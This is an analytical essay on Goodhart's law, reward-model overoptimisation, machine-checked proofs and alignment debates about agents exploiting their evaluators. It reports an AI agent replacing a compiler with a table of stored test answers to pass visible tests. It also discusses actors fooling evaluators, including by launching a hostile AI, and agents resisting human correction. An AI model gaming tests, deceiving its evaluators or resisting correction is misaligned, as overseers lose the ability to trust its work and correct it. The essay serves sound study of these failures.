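Gui and colleagues then tested whether auditing some prompts could improve accuracy on the others. They split the prompts in half and measured tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they capped N at the value that gave the highest accuracy on that half; otherwise they left N at 32. They applied that choice to the other half, then swapped the halves. The cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points for the six failing pairs. The gain across all 65 pairs was 0.85 points, because the rule left N at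 32 for most of them. A softer rule that draws answers at random but favours high ranks did about as well.

The audit needs answers marked as right or wrong. Gui and colleagues also tried to predict where a cap would help from the spread of the highest scores alone, which takes much less work than marking answers. Comparisons based on tail excess were right 98% of the time, but those based on the spread were right only 36% of the time, which is no better than guessing once the margin of error is taken into account. On this evidence, the spread is a poor substitute for marked answers.

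### Up to 8,192 answers

Yano and colleagues tested much stronger selection. They used six reward models to score answers from a public dataset, which has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a language model and a mathematics or programming problem.

In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy would eventually fall as N increased in all of these cases, yet overall accuracy was still rising at N = 8,192. The table gives accuracy for four of the reward models, first for all problems and then for those that Yano and colleagues classed as showing overoptimisation.

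| Reward model | All, N = 32 | All, N = 8,192 | Overoptimised, N = 32 | Overoptimised, N = 8,192 | Overoptimised, with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% |

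The turning point N* helps explain why accuracy still rose even though so many cases would eventually fail. The averages that Yano and colleagues report give an N* of about 22 for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K answers by Llama 3 8B, and about 10^44 for Skywork Llama 8B on competition problems answered by Pythia 12B. In the second case, the scores of correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same spread, so the eventual failure has no practical importance.

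The steep falls in the overoptimised group call for some caution. A draw of 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 includes the pool's top-scored answer more than half the time, so each problem's result depends heavily on whether that answer is right. Problems where it is wrong will tend to look overoptimised.

Yano and colleagues also tried to stop drawing answers before the decline, without marking any of them. Their rule fits two bell curves to the scores of the answers drawn so far and assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents the correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule estimates N* and stops after drawing that many answers or 32, whichever is larger.

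The rule's main benefit was that it needed 21% to 32% fewer draws at the largest setting, where overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. On the overoptimised problems, it recovered only about 30% to 45% of the accuracy lost since N = 32. Always stopping at 32 would have been more accurate on those problems but less accurate overall. The recovery was probably modest partly because real scores are often not normally distributed. For RAMO, the scores of incorrect answers passed a normality test on only about 5% of one set of problems.

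### From choosing answers to training on the score

These results support using current reward models to choose among a few dozen or a few hundred answers to a mathematics problem. The support is weaker for programming, where a developer should grade some answers before relying on the reward model. The results provide very little evidence about selection thousands of times stronger, because a fault confined to the top hundred-thousandth of answers would change accuracy at N = 256 by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

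The tests also counted every wrong answer as equally bad. A wrong action by an agent with access to a company's servers can do far more damage than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, so the same failure rate would matter much more for the agent.

Best-of-N finds a rare fault in the reward model only if the base model happens to write an answer that triggers it. Training can find faults that best-of-N would miss, because it changes the language model in small steps, each starting from the last. If slightly more flattering answers score slightly higher, the next version flatters more, and after enough steps it may regularly write answers that the base model would almost never have produced. Wahi (2026) adds in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that training makes such behaviour reusable, so one fault can affect answers to many different requests.

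However, the size of a change in behaviour does not always match the harm it does. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did, yet reached a higher gold score. Wahi describes a case where only a language model's instructions changed. The new version adopted the vocabulary that an automatic judge preferred, and its pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it was no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

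The Eurus reward model went from helpful to harmful when a different language model wrote the programs it scored. Training gradually turns the base model into a different language model too, so a developer who wants to know whether a reward model is safe to train on has to grade answers from the trained model as well as the base model.

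## Whether the conditions hold in realistic environments

Researchers could measure where selection stopped helping for mathematics problems and simulated robots. Nobody has such a measurement for business strategies, laws or research programmes, so people dispute whether the conditions for failure are likely to hold there. The argument that they do has five premises.

1. A capable agent compares a very large set of plans.
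2. It learned its value model from a small part of that set.
3. The plans with the highest estimates lie outside that part.
4. The agent's errors on those plans are large, mostly in the plans' favour, or larger for more ambitious plans.
5. Nobody notices and corrects the mistakes in time.

If all five conditions hold, the plan the agent chooses will usually be worth less than the agent estimates. It might still be the best plan available, just as an overrated charity can still be the best charity. The argument therefore shows that the agent also chooses badly only if its estimates contain particular kinds of error.

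### How many plans an agent really compares

A 20-step plan with ten possible actions at each step has 10²⁰ versions. No agent scores them all, but AI systems can already run long searches. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result in OpenAI's October 2026 release of AI-written mathematics took about three hours of computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

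One reply is that an AI system built on a language model doesn't search through arbitrary sequences of actions. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* suggests that such a system would choose from human-like plans, because it learned from a huge amount of human writing and its developers trained it to follow directions. Many everyday goals, such as baking bread or winning a chess match, also have built-in standards of success. And a goal can rule out some ways of reaching it. The essay's example is a sprinter who wants the gold medal but wouldn't poison the other runners, even with no risk of getting caught.

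This is a good reply for an assistant that writes one plan and carries it out, since it doesn't select plans by score. The reply is weaker once developers train the assistant on the results of its plans, because training changes which plans it proposes. Human-like plans also include frauds. If one plan in 10,000 is a fraud that outscores every honest plan, an agent that takes the best of 100 plans picks a fraud about 1% of the time, and one that takes the best of 10,000 picks a fraud about 63% of the time.

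Limited goals help only if the agent settles for a plan that is "good enough". An agent that maximises its chance of success will prefer a drastic plan with a 99.9% chance to an ordinary one with a 99% chance. A reader of the essay also doubted that time limits would work, since a system could create a second system that keeps working after the first system's task ends.

### An agent smaller than its world

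Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is large enough to hold that game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of the real world she is trying to change, so her mind is smaller than that world and can't hold an accurate, detailed model of it.

Emmy can't rely on the usual Bayesian guarantees because all of her hypotheses about her world are wrong, whereas Alexei has one that is exactly right about his game. A theoretical agent called AIXI avoids the problem by considering every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI.

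Wrong hypotheses can still be good approximations. Engineers, for example, design safe bridges without modelling each atom in the steel. So although Emmy's size guarantees that she will make errors, it doesn't determine how large those errors are for the plans she picks.

People's reactions are harder to approximate than the behaviour of steel. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes how a recommendation system's suggestions change its users' behaviour, an effect called performativity. A value model that learned from last year's users may be wrong about this year's. The more influence a system has, the further it can push people away from the behaviour in its data, so an agent's data will tend to be least relevant to its most ambitious plans.

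An agent inside the world can also misjudge actions it never takes. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent reasons that it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case much else would go wrong too. It therefore expects the right path to turn out terribly and always goes left. Occasionally choosing at random would correct the error, provided that similar choices come up often enough.

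None of this yet shows that the highest estimates go to unfamiliar plans, but they tend to if estimates for those plans are noisier, as titotal's simulation of speculative charities illustrated. The best counterargument is that most new plans consist of familiar parts. A new hospital has ordinary wards, equipment and staff training, so someone who has seen many hospitals can judge it fairly well. But knowing the parts helps only to the extent that they behave the same way in the new combination.

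### How fast accuracy has to improve

An agent that can compare more plans will probably also have a more accurate value model. Whether the added accuracy is enough to offset the extra selection depends on the tails of the model's errors. In the hiring example, the top-scoring applicant out of a thousand was worth 23 points less than their score. If the manager read a million applications instead, she could keep the shortfall at 23 points by reducing the standard deviation of her errors from 10 to 7.7. Her hire's true value would then rise from 73 to about 88.

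The agent's estimates must improve much more if their errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³. The largest of a million such errors is typically ten times the largest of a thousand, so the agent would have to make all its errors ten times smaller to keep the largest one the same size.

In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one reader argued that an AI system capable of causing an existential catastrophe would have to generalise very well to new situations, and so would handle rare cases well too. The essay's author replied that even a system with unlimited data and computing power would need a correct account of what people want, and that this account could fail in a long tail of unusual cases. The author still saw a strong chance that good prediction would be enough in practice, but knew of no model that could predict when it would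 fail.

### Errors in ambitious plans

Human raters can make a value model's errors one-sided. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* describes Ajeya Cotra's argument that raters have predictable biases, so they will sometimes reward a dishonest answer and penalise an honest one. A value model that learns from their ratings will overrate whatever misleads the raters. Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme version, in which a very intelligent system has to learn its goals from people who are easy to manipulate and who may divide the world into the wrong categories.

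Ambitious plans are harder to evaluate, partly because their effects last longer, but they can also do far more good. A successful vaccine may be worth more than thousands of ordinary medical projects combined. If true value is at least as heavy-tailed as error and the two are independent, a very high estimate may come mostly from true value rather than error.

Error may have a heavier tail than true value, since most real measures work only because people keep noticing and fixing their failures. Reinforcement learning agents that exploit a faulty score also often reach very high scores, which suggests the same thing. But nobody has measured either tail for large real-world plans, and error that depends on the plan can reverse what the tails alone would imply. It is therefore plausible but unproven that errors are large and harmful among the highest-rated options, and most of the disagreement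 is about this premise.

### Whether correction comes in time

People rarely follow one plan from the start of a project to the finish. They usually try something, see what happens and change course. A reader of *Two Tales of AI Takeover* recommended giving AI systems short tasks with results that people can check, such as using an hour of computing to design a building that will pass review. The reader's example of a bad task was putting up the building and penalising the system if it falls down ten years later. If an agent approves one plan a month and learns each plan's result after ten years, it will have approved 120 plans before its first correction.

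How much it helps to correct mistakes also depends on whether common or rare ones cause most of the damage. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million, whose claims reach N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, the insurer learns to prevent fires of that kind. According to the essay, the insurer's expected profit is minus infinity both before and after these improvements, because the largest fires are still to come.

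The essay's figures don't support this. If monthly claims are never below $1 million, they average $3 million. Months with claims above $25 million, which come about once a decade, contribute only $0.6 million of that average. Preventing all the smaller fires would therefore make the insurer profitable. The essay's conclusion would follow if claims reached N million dollars every √N months, because the average would then be infinite no matter how many smaller fires the insurer prevented. Readers pointed out that even then, an insurer's liability has a limit.

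A limit on losses doesn't help much if one loss ends the project, as it did for Knight Capital. Maier and colleagues add that a capable agent may resist correction because human control blocks some of the highest-scoring courses of action. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* replies that an action can be useful for a goal without being best by all of an agent's values. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people wouldn't do it. Likewise, a system that pursues each goal only as a way of being helpful might accept correction. This reply assumes developers have succeeded in training those wider values. An agent might also look for errors in its own values before it acts, though researchers disagree about whether it has to.

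### The case for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. The options in their argument are trained models, and training does the selecting. They split a trained model's shortfall from the best possible model into three parts:

- approximation error, because the network can't represent the best model exactly;
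- estimation error, because the training data are finite;
- optimisation error, because training stops before it finds the best fit to those data.

They state that none of the three errors can be negative, but optimisation error can be, since a model whose training stopped early sometimes does better on new data than the one that fits the training data best. This mistake barely affects the argument, because the total shortfall is still almost certainly above zero. They also state that no formal objective fully captures what the developer wants.

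The next step in the argument, that strong optimisation will eventually reduce true value, is much weaker. Maier and colleagues call this a "plausible default". They argue that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than true value, which they think is unlikely when the score leaves many features unconstrained. But some error is always present, even in the hiring example, where more selection always helped.

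Omitting a feature from the score can be harmless even when the resulting error has a heavy tail. Suppose true value is the sum of two independent features, A and B, and the score measures only A. The error is then −B. If B is occasionally disastrous, the error has a much heavier upper tail than true value does. But selecting for A leaves B at its average, so each extra point of score raises expected true value by one point. The omission does harm when the agent can raise its score by sacrificing the omitted feature, as in Neth's example of happiness and beauty.

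The comparison of tails also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Maier and colleagues note that a developer can replace a loss with any score that ranks models the same way, and they use e^(−loss), which is at most 1 if the loss is never negative. Training would favour the same models under another such score, but the error could have a very different tail.

Maier and colleagues are right that developers can't locate the turning point in advance if selection will be far stronger than in any test. This also makes it hard to choose a limit, because nobody can tell whether it lies below the turning point. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity, but they don't say how early to stop or how much to restrict it. Restricting capacity could make the results worse, as smaller reward models did in Gao and colleagues'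 experiments. A limit may still be a sensible precaution if the possible loss is irreversible and the benefits of further optimisation can wait. The case for a limit depends on how likely and how severe the loss is, which Goodhart's law does not determine.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closest to evaluating arbitrarily strange options exactly. A formal proof sets out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly AI has changed this work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took people about 20 years of combined labour. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to write a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians.

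On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. The release contained 722 papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model had attempted. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

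For a formal proof, the estimated value is the checker's verdict, and the true value is whether the proof establishes the formal statement. If the checker has no bugs, the two always agree, even for a proof found by a huge search.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a natural-looking Lean version that is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That slip is harmless, since no proof of the statement will pass. A slip that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. For instance, if the statement includes an assumption that nothing can satisfy, a proof is trivial and the checker will accept it. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof could learn to make such slips if its developers reward it for accepted proofs.

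Some statements are much easier to check than others. The release included a theorem that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's mathematical library. By contrast, the company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and the strongest evidence that they are right is that the proof worked.

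The author also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result. As of November, nobody had systematically compared the other formal statements with the papers, though the author had no reason to expect problems.

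The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The proof exploited a bug that could make Lean accept any theorem, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, writes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that his team released a fix one hour after receiving the bug report. An independent checker did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

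DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. They regard the October papers as pollution that will overwhelm limited human attention. Their objection has little force against a checked proof if true value means that a theorem is correct, but it has more if true value means that a result helps people understand mathematics, which Lean doesn't measure.

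### Software judged by tests

Programmers usually judge software by running tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when AI agents write programs to pass them. Its 30 tasks ranged from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests combined the same features as real users would, without adding requirements.

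Nearly all the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but they often failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

The clearest failure came when the agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote several versions, and a search program kept the one with the highest visible score.

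| Version | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler, written earlier | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers, selected | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs. The selected version simply looked them up.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the part that grouped results couldn't use columns that another part had joined. This is direct evidence that a plan made of sound parts can be unsound as a whole.

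Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that an agent raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. That label is too broad, since part of the gap may exist only because combined features are harder to get right. The compiler is better evidence about selection, because the search replaced a program that partly worked with one that didn't work at all.

More search didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which supports the reply that better agents also do better work. Agents released since the May 2026 study may do better still.

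Professional programmers also reject much code that passes its tests. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study in which the evaluator METR asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so the study is better evidence of how much the tests missed than of what the agents could have achieved.

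Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to check one particular change, so they can fail a correct solution that works differently. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that most tests check only the finished code, not how the agent produced it. An agent that copied a published fix would pass without having found the fault itself.

### Four domains compared

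| Condition | Go | Machine-checked proof | Software judged by tests | Long-range plans in society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options compared | Very large | Very large | Often large | Small for human planners, potentially very large for AI |
| What the estimate covers | Positions from self-play | Every possible proof | Cases the tests include | Past plans, mostly modest ones |
| Top-scored options outside that range | Mainly when an opponent leads the game there | Never | Common in large programs | Likely for ambitious plans |
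| Errors at the top | Large, but limited to one game | Rare checker bugs and wrong statements | Broken programs that pass | Unknown, and possibly in favour of plans that mislead people |
| Correction | After every game | Usually before anyone relies on the result | Often quick once users find a fault | Often years later, sometimes impossible |

The argument that an agent's value estimates fail at extreme options is weakest for proving theorems and strongest for long-range plans in society. An agent making such plans has few comparable cases to learn from, people respond to what it does, and nobody can rerun history to see how another plan would have turned out. But these plans also have the least direct evidence, because no one has measured how an AI agent's estimates for them compare with the results.

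Planners can divide a long-range plan into stages and correct it along the way, as developers do with software. A city with a thirty-year transport plan can build one railway line, count the passengers and revise the rest. The city can then correct errors that appear in the passenger numbers within a few years. This doesn't help if the line's most important effect is on where people build homes two decades later.

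## Whether an agent must search for errors in its own values

The argument that long-range planning fails rests on the assumption that an agent compares a vast number of plans and picks the one with the highest estimate. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that such an agent will choose a plan it badly overrates, even when its goal is simple. Turner then argued that agents don't have to plan this way, and that an agent with suitable values would have no reason to look for plans it would overrate. Several researchers accepted the first argument but doubted that the alternative avoids the problem.

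### An agent that wants a high rating

Turner and Baker consider AI systems with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and an evaluator that rates them. Suppose the developers want as many diamonds as possible and manage to give the actor exactly one aim, to find the plan with the highest rating. The argument against this design has three premises.

1. If a plan that fools the evaluator and a plan that makes diamonds have the same rating, they serve the actor's aim equally well.
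2. Some of the possible plans fool the evaluator into giving a higher rating than any honest plan can earn.
3. A capable actor will find one of those plans.

It follows that the developers get a plan that fools the evaluator and may get no diamonds at all.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it covers only an actor that aims for high ratings when it plans. Turner does not object to developers using an evaluator to reward a system during training. The argument also does not depend on the actor tampering with the machine that produces the ratings. It would still apply if the rating were whatever Albert Einstein would have said about the plan after thinking it over.

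Most of the dispute about this design concerns premise 2. Turner and Baker support it by considering how different evaluators could fail. If a group of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years considering each plan, some long sequence of actions will impair their minds and make them give it a huge score. A formula that counts the diamonds in a predicted future can fail because the prediction is wrong or because the formula counts something that isn't a diamond. A learned concept of diamonds will respond more strongly to some other object than to real diamonds, much as image classifiers do with adversarial examples. The same problem arises for goals as modest as planting flowers or moving a single strawberry, so Turner and Baker conclude that it comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

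Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. These figures are judgements, but the record of machine learning supports them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes every machine learning system of its time as vulnerable to adversarial attack. The Go program KataGo kept losing to new attacks after three different defences.

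Premise 2 has exceptions. No plan can fool an evaluator that gives a score of 1 to one exact way of sitting in a chair chewing gum and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this example and narrowed the claim to plans that the developers could not have specified themselves. Proof checkers are a harder case for the narrowed claim, because they reliably judge proofs that no developer could have written. But Turner had in mind evaluators that judge a plan's effects on the world, which proof checkers don't do.

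Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that an evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its errors. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan. A plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond is hard to judge alone, but much easier with the reasoning that produced it. A good evaluator would also reject any plan to make the actor much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. Turner and Baker doubt that an evaluator can keep up with the actor, because judging a plan is no longer easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the evaluator judges plans.

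An agent with no separate actor has the same problem if it rates every possible plan and chooses the one with the highest rating. This still picks out the largest overestimates, even though no part of the agent is trying to deceive anyone. Arbital's objection to a Bayesian correction is that the search also finds the flaws in the prior. If so, the correction doesn't remove the danger.

Turner and Baker add that plans which fool an evaluator indirectly may greatly outnumber those that do it directly. Suppose plans have 100 steps, with ten possible actions at each. If persuading the evaluator directly takes 50 specific actions, but launching a hostile AI system that does the persuading takes only 30, plans that launch the system have 20 more steps free to vary. There are then 10²⁰ times as many of these plans, so even an actor choosing at random among the top-rated plans would almost certainly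 launch the hostile system.

### The two children

Turner and Baker illustrate the difference between wanting ratings and wanting results with a story about a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. In one version, she raises an evaluation-child, who cares only about doing what she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and in the other she raises a value-child, who cares about the hard work and good behavior themselves.

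At first the two children behave alike. Then the evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, starts to rate any plan more highly if it involves spending time near the gym. He works a little less and goes to the gym more. Years later, he discovers that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of his mother returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The value-child could learn the same facts about his mother but would have no use for them.

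Both children predict the consequences of their plans and compare plans by rating them, but they have different goals. The evaluation-child wants a plan that his mother would rate highly, and hard work matters to him only when it raises the rating. The value-child wants to work hard and uses his ratings only to choose how. If someone offered both children a plan that they knew would earn a top rating without any work, the evaluation-child would accept it and the value-child would refuse.

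This is clear for the children but harder to define for software. Turner sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes to the plan, and adopts the first one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this until it finds no improvement. Shah objected that the program also seems to exist only to raise the output of an evaluator, which in this case is its own estimate of the number of diamonds. Turner tried several general definitions and admitted that none was sufficient.

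Shah then described the narrower distinction that Turner seemed to be making. One agent uses its world model to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the other uses its world model to predict what number its diamond evaluator will output. Shah noted that both agents still choose plans based on a fallible model's predictions. Turner replied that the agents would also come up with different plans, because each would have learned to generate the kind of plan that had worked for it before, and that only the agent that wanted a high evaluator output would tend to think of studying the evaluator for weaknesses.

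### Why imperfect values might be enough

Turner's positive claim starts from the view that a person who values candy has thousands of small dispositions that affect decisions in particular situations. If one of them disappeared, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry, the person would still value candy. Likewise, one student may care slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both will probably do well at school. Values of this kind guide a search for good plans, but no part of the person searches for whatever would stimulate those dispositions most.

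An agent that can think about its own planning can treat "search every possible plan and take the one I rate highest" as a plan and predict its consequences. Vivek Hebbar, a commenter on Turner's work, explained that such an agent knows it must overrate some plans, predicts that an unlimited search would find one of them, and so rates that search low. It instead does something more sensible, such as improving its methods for making diamonds. Its values therefore need to be accurate only for the plans it is likely to consider. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, a follow-up essay by Turner, calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

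Human beings are the main evidence. Someone who is in a bad mood when choosing between three research projects may pass over the best one, but doesn't expect the mistake to be fatal. Turner also imagines a kind man who becomes violent whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this when he is elsewhere, he will stay away and try to change.

People show that an agent can pursue its goals without perfect values. But a choice between three projects involves very little selection, so it is weak evidence about an agent that considers millions of plans. People also fool themselves, as in another of Turner's examples, where someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it will stimulate the economy and help others. Turner thinks agents will outgrow such motivated reasoning as they become more intelligent.

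The commenter tailcalled gave a more serious example, in which the value-child reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that the child could make this mistake, but replied that he wouldn't have been looking for it.

An agent can find errors without looking for them. Tian and colleagues tested planners with no component designed to exploit errors in the world model, yet longer searches often replaced working plans with ones that failed.

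Turner could fairly reply that those planners had no way to consider whether to search less. Adding a check on their plans helped, but less so when the search was longer. A reflective agent would face a similar difficulty, since its sense of which lines of thought are safe is also a learned estimate. Reflection should therefore help, but how much depends on whether that estimate stays accurate as the agent thinks of stranger plans.

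### Who decides what counts as an error

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argued that the conflict with the designer remains in Turner's design. If Byrnes wants an AI system to make diamonds, Turner's approach produces a system that wants diamonds as the system understands them, while the other approach produces one that wants diamonds as the evaluator understands them. Either understanding can differ from what Byrnes meant. If it does, Byrnes will think the system has exploited a loophole, while Turner's system will think it has found a clever way to make diamonds. Byrnes called the conflict "just off-stage", and it seems to vanish only if one forgets the designer.

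Byrnes agreed that some evaluators are likely to fail catastrophically, especially fixed ones that assess only consequences and are given a huge range of strange plans. An evaluator that keeps learning, and that lowers a plan's score for seeming sketchy, should do better. Byrnes also thought it almost a tautology that people do what feels like a good idea, so in that sense everyone has an evaluator. In Byrnes's account, only a hedonist explicitly plans to make that feeling as strong as possible.

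Turner agreed with this distinction. After a conversation with Byrnes, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to unclear writing. In December 2022, Turner added a clarification that the criticism applied only to agents that mainly or solely optimise the evaluator's output. The clarification doesn't address Byrnes's point about whose understanding of diamonds counts.

Shah's main reply was that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with values that were already right. If developers give a child good values, the danger is over, but they might instead get an "almost-value-child". The child in Shah's example values challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if developers mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewarded an AI system for producing it, the system might learn to value such pictures.

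The design with an evaluator can go wrong in two places, because the developers must find a sound evaluator and make the actor care about it. With direct values, they only have to instil the right ones. Shah was not persuaded that one such gap must be better than two, because that depends on how large the gaps are. If a system optimised for Shah's own evaluation of what is good, Shah would expect little harm from the difference between Shah's current goals and the goals Shah would reach after long reflection. The only gap that mattered would be between the plans Shah rated highly and the plans that actually served those goals.

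Shah also argued that both approaches require developers to judge the system's plans accurately. To instil the right values, developers must reward the right behaviour, and if they can judge plans accurately enough to do that, they already have a sound evaluator. Shah called this argument loose, since instilling values might require much less accuracy than withstanding an actor that is trying to exploit the evaluator.

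That difference could be large. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates one plan in a million. If training uses 10,000 randomly chosen plans, there is about a 1% chance that they include one of these. An actor that searches ten million plans will almost certainly find one. Turner likewise distinguishes between correctly rewarding everything that happens in training and correctly rating everything that could happen. The advantage shrinks if training leads the system towards overrated plans, as it can when each version of a language model learns from the previous version's highest-scoring answers.

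Charles Foster, who defended Turner's approach in a long exchange with Shah, eventually agreed that the approach was not obviously better but still found it more promising. Shah leaned slightly the other way, because people don't yet know which values they would want an AI system to have.

### Diamonds and liemonds

The clearest example of the remaining problem comes from a forum discussion, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* In it, DaemonicSigil imagined "liemonds", fake diamonds that are much cheaper to make than real ones. The developers want diamonds, but the concept the AI system learned in training also includes liemonds. The system considers three plans: simulating other superintelligent systems that may be hostile, researching how to make diamonds, and researching how to make liemonds.

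Suppose the system has 100 units of resources, and making a diamond takes 10 units while making a liemond takes 1. Suppose also that a simulated superintelligence would fool an evaluator into giving a rating of 1,000 while producing nothing. For any plan, U is the rating, V is the value to the developers, and A is the value by the agent's own standard, which counts diamonds and liemonds equally.

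| Plan | Rating (U) | Value by the agent's standard (A) | Value to the developers (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate a hostile superintelligence | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Make diamonds | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Make liemonds | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The total error again splits in two:

U − V = (U − A) + (A − V)

For the simulation, the whole error of 1,000 is in the first bracket, U − A. An agent that wants a high rating chooses this plan, while Turner's reflective agent predicts that it would produce nothing and rejects it. For the liemonds, the whole error of 100 is in the second bracket, A − V. The reflective agent chooses them and is satisfied, because by its own standard it has made no mistake. Turner and Baker's argument is about the first kind of error, which the agent would itself count as a mistake, while Byrnes and DaemonicSigil are discussing the second, the difference between what the agent values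 and what its developers wanted.

An agent may not be able to tell which kind of error it faces. In an example from Shah, a system that values diamonds finds that it can save energy by allowing some impurities. It has to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being one, and its developers might draw the line elsewhere. With fleets of factories, even a 0.001% saving is enormous, so the system has a strong reason to examine borderline cases.

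Foster, writing in the thread as cfoster0, doubted that the system would ever come up with liemonds. In training, the developers rewarded it for obtaining diamonds, so it learned to think about how diamonds form or are made. When it wants more, it will study geology or look up how people make them, and what it finds will be about diamonds. Liemonds come from a different process, so the system is unlikely to make them by accident. It would have a reason to invent them only if it wanted the highest possible score from its own value model, and Foster denied that a system with values must want that.

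DaemonicSigil thought that any system at least as intelligent as a person would have the idea. People who value saving lives already consider uploading minds into computers, although none of their ancestors saved a life that way. Uploading is a bizarre loophole by the standard of what evolution selected for, since an uploaded person has no genes. Restricting what the system can think about might reduce the number of routes to liemonds from 1,000 to five, but a good planner would still search for those five. DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why a learned habit of avoiding bad plans should generalise better than the value model itself.

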